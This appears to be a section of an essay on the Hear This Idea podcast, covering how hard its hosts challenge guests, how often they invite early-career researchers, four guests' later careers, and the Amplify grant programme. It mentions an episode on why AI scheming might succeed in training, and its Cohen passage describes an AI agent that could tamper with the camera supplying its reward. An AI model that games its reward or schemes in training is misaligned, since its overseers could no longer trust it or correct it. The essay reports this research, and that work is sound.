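The hosts have good reason to argue less with their guests. Listeners who reviewed the show liked how clearly guests explained their work, and guests who have to defend every claim have less time to explain it. Many guests also know far more about their subject than the hosts do, so a host's objection may take ten minutes to answer and teach the audience little.

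Ouagrham-Gormley's view that security experts underestimate the obstacles to bioweapons is contested, and Grilo evidently thought readers should see another. He was not criticising Righetti, who conducted the interview. But people who listened only to the episode would depend on Righetti to raise the best objections, and might hear only one side of the dispute.

The episode notes suggest that the hosts do raise objections, usually as questions. In the notes for the episode with Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, on the argument that AI could cause explosive economic growth, Moorhouse and Righetti ask whether regulation, power supplies or a shortage of data would prevent it. They also ask why academic economists show so little interest if such growth is so plausible. With Carlsmith, they cover reasons why scheming might do better or worse in training. The notes can't show how hard the hosts pressed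 when an answer was weak, which was the subject of their own question.

Some listeners wanted more disagreement from 80,000 Hours too. In July 2020 a forum user proposed that its podcast host debates, and the post got 61 karma and 13 comments. Moorhouse and Righetti did something similar eight months later, when they debated the presenters of Increments. In such a debate, the hosts defend a position instead of testing a guest's, so it only partly answers the complaint. 80,000 Hours has sought criticism more systematically. In November 2024 Wiblin invited forum users to join an advisory group that would regularly react to episodes.

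## Early-career researchers and new podcasts

A podcast can help its guests as well as its listeners. Moorhouse and Righetti set out to bring academic research to people outside universities, and a student with no public profile has more to gain from that than a professor with several books. How much the show helps such students depends first on how often it invites them.

The table classifies the first-named guest of each episode by the job that Moorhouse and Righetti gave in their notes. The first row covers students, people about to start a doctorate, and junior researchers without a doctorate. Senior researchers are lecturers, professors, fellows who teach at a college, people with "senior" in their title, and heads of research teams or programmes. The "unclear" row is mostly research fellows and others with a doctorate, who may or may not have been in their first post.

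| Career stage when the episode came out | Episodes 1–20 (2020) | Episodes 60–84 (2023–2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Early-career | 4 | 2 |
| Unclear | 4 | 2 |
| Senior researcher | 7 | 17 |
| Mainly another kind of work | 5 | 4 |

The share of clearly early-career guests fell from 20% to 8%. The two such guests in the later run, Michael Cohen and Guive Assadi, appeared in consecutive episodes in the summer of 2023, and none of the 17 guests since then was clearly early-career.

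Job titles can exaggerate seniority, especially in AI research, where many organisations are young. Jaime Sevilla counts as senior in the later run because he was director of Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, but less than three years earlier he had been about to start a PhD. Michael Aird had been a teacher and a stand-up comedian before his research jobs. Adding these two, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos and the two unclear cases raises the later total to eight of 25, or 32%. Counting the unclear cases in the first run as well gives eight of 20, or 40%. The gap is much smaller on this count, but the later share is still lower. After the hosts left Cambridge, they no longer had a ready supply of students.

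The same count isn't possible for AXRP, because Filan lists guests' names without their positions. His show probably suits junior researchers better than Hear This Idea does, because he focuses on one piece of research at a time. His first guest, in 2020, was Adam Gleave, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, who explained his paper on defeating trained AI agents with opponents that behave in unexpected ways. Early-career guests on Hear This Idea have sometimes talked about something other than their research.

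### Four early-career guests

Neel Nanda, a final-year undergraduate in April 2020, was one of them. One technique he described for building habits was to attach a very small action to a reliable trigger. He wanted to take the stairs at work, so he trained himself to look at them whenever he felt the cold metal of the office door handle. He also suggested imagining that a plan had already failed and asking what went wrong.

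Nanda already had a reputation in Cambridge. According to the Hear This Idea episode *Neel Nanda on Effective Planning and Building Habits that Stick*, he had come top of his year twice, won two gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and run public workshops on planning. The hosts linked to his teaching notes and a feedback form, so the episode may have brought him some readers. It could not have publicised his AI research, which he had not yet done.

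Much larger audiences heard Neel Nanda later. He appeared twice on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in February 2023, in *Neel Nanda on What is Going on Inside Neural Networks* and, a week later, *Neel Nanda on Avoiding an AI Catastrophe with Mechanistic Interpretability*. By then he was an independent AI safety researcher. Filan also interviewed him that year. In July 2025 Wiblin recorded a long interview with him for 80,000 Hours, when Nanda was running Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Wiblin told listeners that Nanda was among a handful of people who had helped the field grow from a small effort to one with hundreds of contributors. That role is enough to explain the invitation and is unrelated to habits or planning.

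Sevilla's first interview, in July 2020, was a little closer to the work he became known for. He was then a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and had been a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He discussed forecasting, which became his career, as well as how social scientists infer causes from natural experiments, whether the effects of the Atlantic slave trade persist in people's culture, and what quantum computers might do to cryptography.

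Moorhouse interviewed Sevilla again in March 2023, about how fast the computing power used to train AI was growing and whether developers would run out of text to train on. *The Epoch AI Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* (Henshall, 2024) profiled him in TIME 15 months later, and he discussed similar topics that October in AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (Filan, 2024). Moorhouse's second interview came before this wider attention, so it is a better example than the first of the hosts finding someone early. But Sevilla was already leading Epoch, and a journalist looking for someone to explain trends in AI could have found him easily.

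Cohen was still a student in June 2023, and his episode fits the claim best. Most of it was about *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, a paper he wrote with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. In its thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an AI agent as its reward. During training, the number on the box and the camera's reading always match, so the agent can't tell which one it is supposed to increase. If it settles on the camera's reading, it could get a perfect score by interfering with the camera, without making the world any better.

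In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the hosts spent about 20 minutes on the basics before turning to the paper. They asked what reinforcement learning is, how it differs from learning from labelled examples, and where ChatGPT fits in. Moorhouse also warned listeners that Cohen was describing one way advanced AI could go wrong, and that there were many other reasons to worry about it. Someone who would have given up on the paper could follow its argument after this introduction, but it is unknown how many such people listened.

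Before the episode came out, Cohen had published on cautious AI agents and had a postdoctoral position at Berkeley with Stuart Russell, one of the best-known researchers in AI, so the episode can't have won him that job. He later discussed AI regulation on a smaller policy podcast, but he does not appear in Filan's list of AXRP guests up to June 2026, and no interview with him on a clearly larger show has turned up.

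Assadi came on the following month to discuss his paper *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* He was a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI and had a master's degree in history. The paper is about what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition, rather than anyone's deliberate choice, determines what happens to the world. He and the hosts discussed whether such a future would be an existential catastrophe, how digital minds and space settlement might lead to it, and whether a world government or strong global coordination could prevent it. The interview lasted two hours, which is long for a paper by someone so early in his career. The hosts probably found him easily, since they had interviewed the centre's acting director, Ben Garfinkel, two months earlier.

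Filan interviewed Assadi in February 2026, two and a half years later. By then Assadi was chief of staff at Mechanize, a company, and had written a blog post arguing that people should give AI systems property rights. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he put the risk of an outcome like human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10% if people followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. Both interviews were about what competition between powerful agents might do to humanity, but Filan now had a new and provocative argument to discuss, and he spent much of the conversation testing it against historical conquests. When he asked where listeners could find more of Assadi's thinking, Assadi named his blog and Twitter account.

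### Why later success proves little

None of the four appears to have publicly credited Hear This Idea with a job, a collaboration or a later invitation. The podcast may still have helped them, since people rarely explain in public how they got an invitation. Guests could plausibly benefit from practice at explaining their work, or from having a recording to send to people, but nobody has measured these benefits.

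The main difficulty is that the hosts chose their guests. They invited an Olympiad medallist, a former Oxford research fellow, a student with several papers and a researcher at a leading AI governance centre. People with records like these are more likely than most to become prominent whether or not they go on a podcast. If Moorhouse and Righetti are good at spotting promising people, their guests will do well even if the interviews have no effect.

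The four are also an unrepresentative sample, since two of them are easy to remember because they became well known. A fair test would compare every early-career guest with similar students who never went on the show. Those guests include Tobias Cremer and Tads Ciecierski-Holmes, the two students in the show's first four interviews. The 45 episodes counted above include only six clearly early-career people, so the comparison could detect only a very large effect. More direct evidence would be a jump in a paper's readership in the week of an episode, or an employer who first heard of a researcher through the show.

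Larger shows sometimes interviewed guests before Hear This Idea did. Filan interviewed Katja Grace in AXRP's tenth episode, well before she went on Hear This Idea. Shows that cover the same small field will often pick the same people without one following the other.

### The Amplify grants

In October 2022, Moorhouse and Righetti announced Amplify, a grant programme to help newcomers more directly. Grants would range from $500 to $10,000, and recipients could spend them on equipment, their own time or help from people such as audio editors. Recipients would also get access to a shared Slack workspace. Toby Tremlett, a writer and podcaster, handled the applications with input from the hosts.

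In Hear This Idea's *Amplify creative grants*, the hosts named four ways in which a project might do some good:

- **Field building:** summarising work in a young research field, such as AI alignment or welfare biology, and inspiring people to do more of it.
- **Advocacy:** changing minds in a small but influential audience, such as policymakers or entrepreneurs.
- **Information:** helping people who already care about a problem to find and digest the relevant research, or doing new research and communicating it.
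- **Community building:** drawing people into effective altruism or a part of it. The hosts thought this was "perhaps the greatest effect" of podcasts like 80,000 Hours.

They particularly wanted projects for neglected audiences, including people who don't speak English, and were unlikely to fund another general introduction to effective altruism. They had planned to review applications until the end of November, but by 22 October they had enough good ones to use up the money.

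That money was supposed to come from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, through a scheme that let outside people choose grants. FTX collapsed a few weeks later. The hosts explained in Hear This Idea's *Amplify grantees* that, because of the wrongdoing at FTX, they did not want to use its money for the project. The Nonlinear Emergency Fund helped them find a new donor, whom they did not name, and that donor provided all the money the grantees received. Drew Spartz of Nonlinear, an organisation that supports AI safety projects, handled much of the logistics.

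The hosts announced 11 grants in March 2023.

| Grantees | Project | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Laura González Salmerón, Pablo Stafforini, Pablo Melchor | La bisagra de la historia, an interview podcast | Spanish |
| James Ozden, Amy Odene | How I Learned to Love Shrimp, a podcast on animal advocacy | English |
| Leah Pierson, Sophie Gibert | Bio(un)ethical, a podcast on bioethics | English |
| Jérémy Perret | Audio, text and visual material on AI safety | French |
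| Akash Wasil | A podcast on AI strategy and governance | English |
| Ben Yeoh | Ben Yeoh Chats, an existing interview podcast | English |
| Varun Agrawal | A podcast on planning a career that does good | Hindi mixed with English |
| Trevor Martin | A video introduction to forecasting | English |
| Nathan Barnard | A social science podcast | English |
| Madeleine Chang | A blog on space governance | English |
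| Pablo Rosado | AltruFísica, a blog and YouTube channel | Spanish |

The hosts did not publish the size of each grant. If all 11 were within the advertised range, the total was between $5,500 and $110,000.

Some of the grants supported early-career researchers more directly than an interview does. Pierson and Gibert were both doctoral students, and on Bio(un)ethical they question experts about rules in medicine and research, such as whether ethics review boards do more harm than good. Wasil wanted his interviews to help new AI governance researchers learn the field faster. Barnard's grant paid for a microphone and software for a new podcast.

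### How far the grants carried

La bisagra de la historia ("the hinge of history"), How I Learned to Love Shrimp and Bio(un)ethical all launched. It is unconfirmed whether they were still publishing in late 2026, and no follow-up from Hear This Idea's hosts has been found on how many of the 11 grantees finished their planned projects. Wasil, Agrawal and Barnard were still starting their podcasts when the hosts announced the grants.

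How I Learned to Love Shrimp has the best-documented connection with Hear This Idea's audience. In November 2023 Moorhouse and Righetti released one of its episodes in their feed, an interview with David Coman-Hidy, a former president of the animal advocacy group The Humane League. They released it two days after their own interview about the science of animal welfare, when listeners had just had a reason to care about the subject. The episode notes introduce Ozden and Odene's podcast but don't mention the Amplify grant.

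The four projects in other languages could take the programme furthest beyond Hear This Idea's listeners, since many people who would follow an interview in Spanish or Hindi would not listen to two hours of English. No audience figures for these projects have turned up. At least one grantee had ties to the show's circle. Stafforini also maintains the online bibliography that includes Hear This Idea's interview with Mike Hinge, so that listing looks less independent.

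A commenter on the announcement asked whether paying for new podcasts was the best use of the money. They guessed that an episode of Lex Fridman's interview show reached 1 to 10 million people, and that $20,000 to $100,000 might persuade him to interview a suitable guest. A new podcast with a $10,000 grant might reach 100 to 10,000 people per episode. Even on the guesses most favourable to the new podcast, it would need 100 episodes to reach as many people as one of Fridman's. The commenter also gave reasons to prefer the small show, saying that its listeners might be more willing to change their minds and that Fridman was already interviewing people like the philosopher Nick Bostrom without being paid to.

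Hear This Idea's share of the credit is hard to isolate. The donor supplied the money, Spartz did much of the administration, and the grantees made the programmes. Moorhouse and Righetti contributed the idea, their name and their judgement about what to fund, which may have mattered most to people with no track record. For Yeoh, who already had a podcast, the grant only paid for studio time. As of July 2026, the hosts had not announced a second round.
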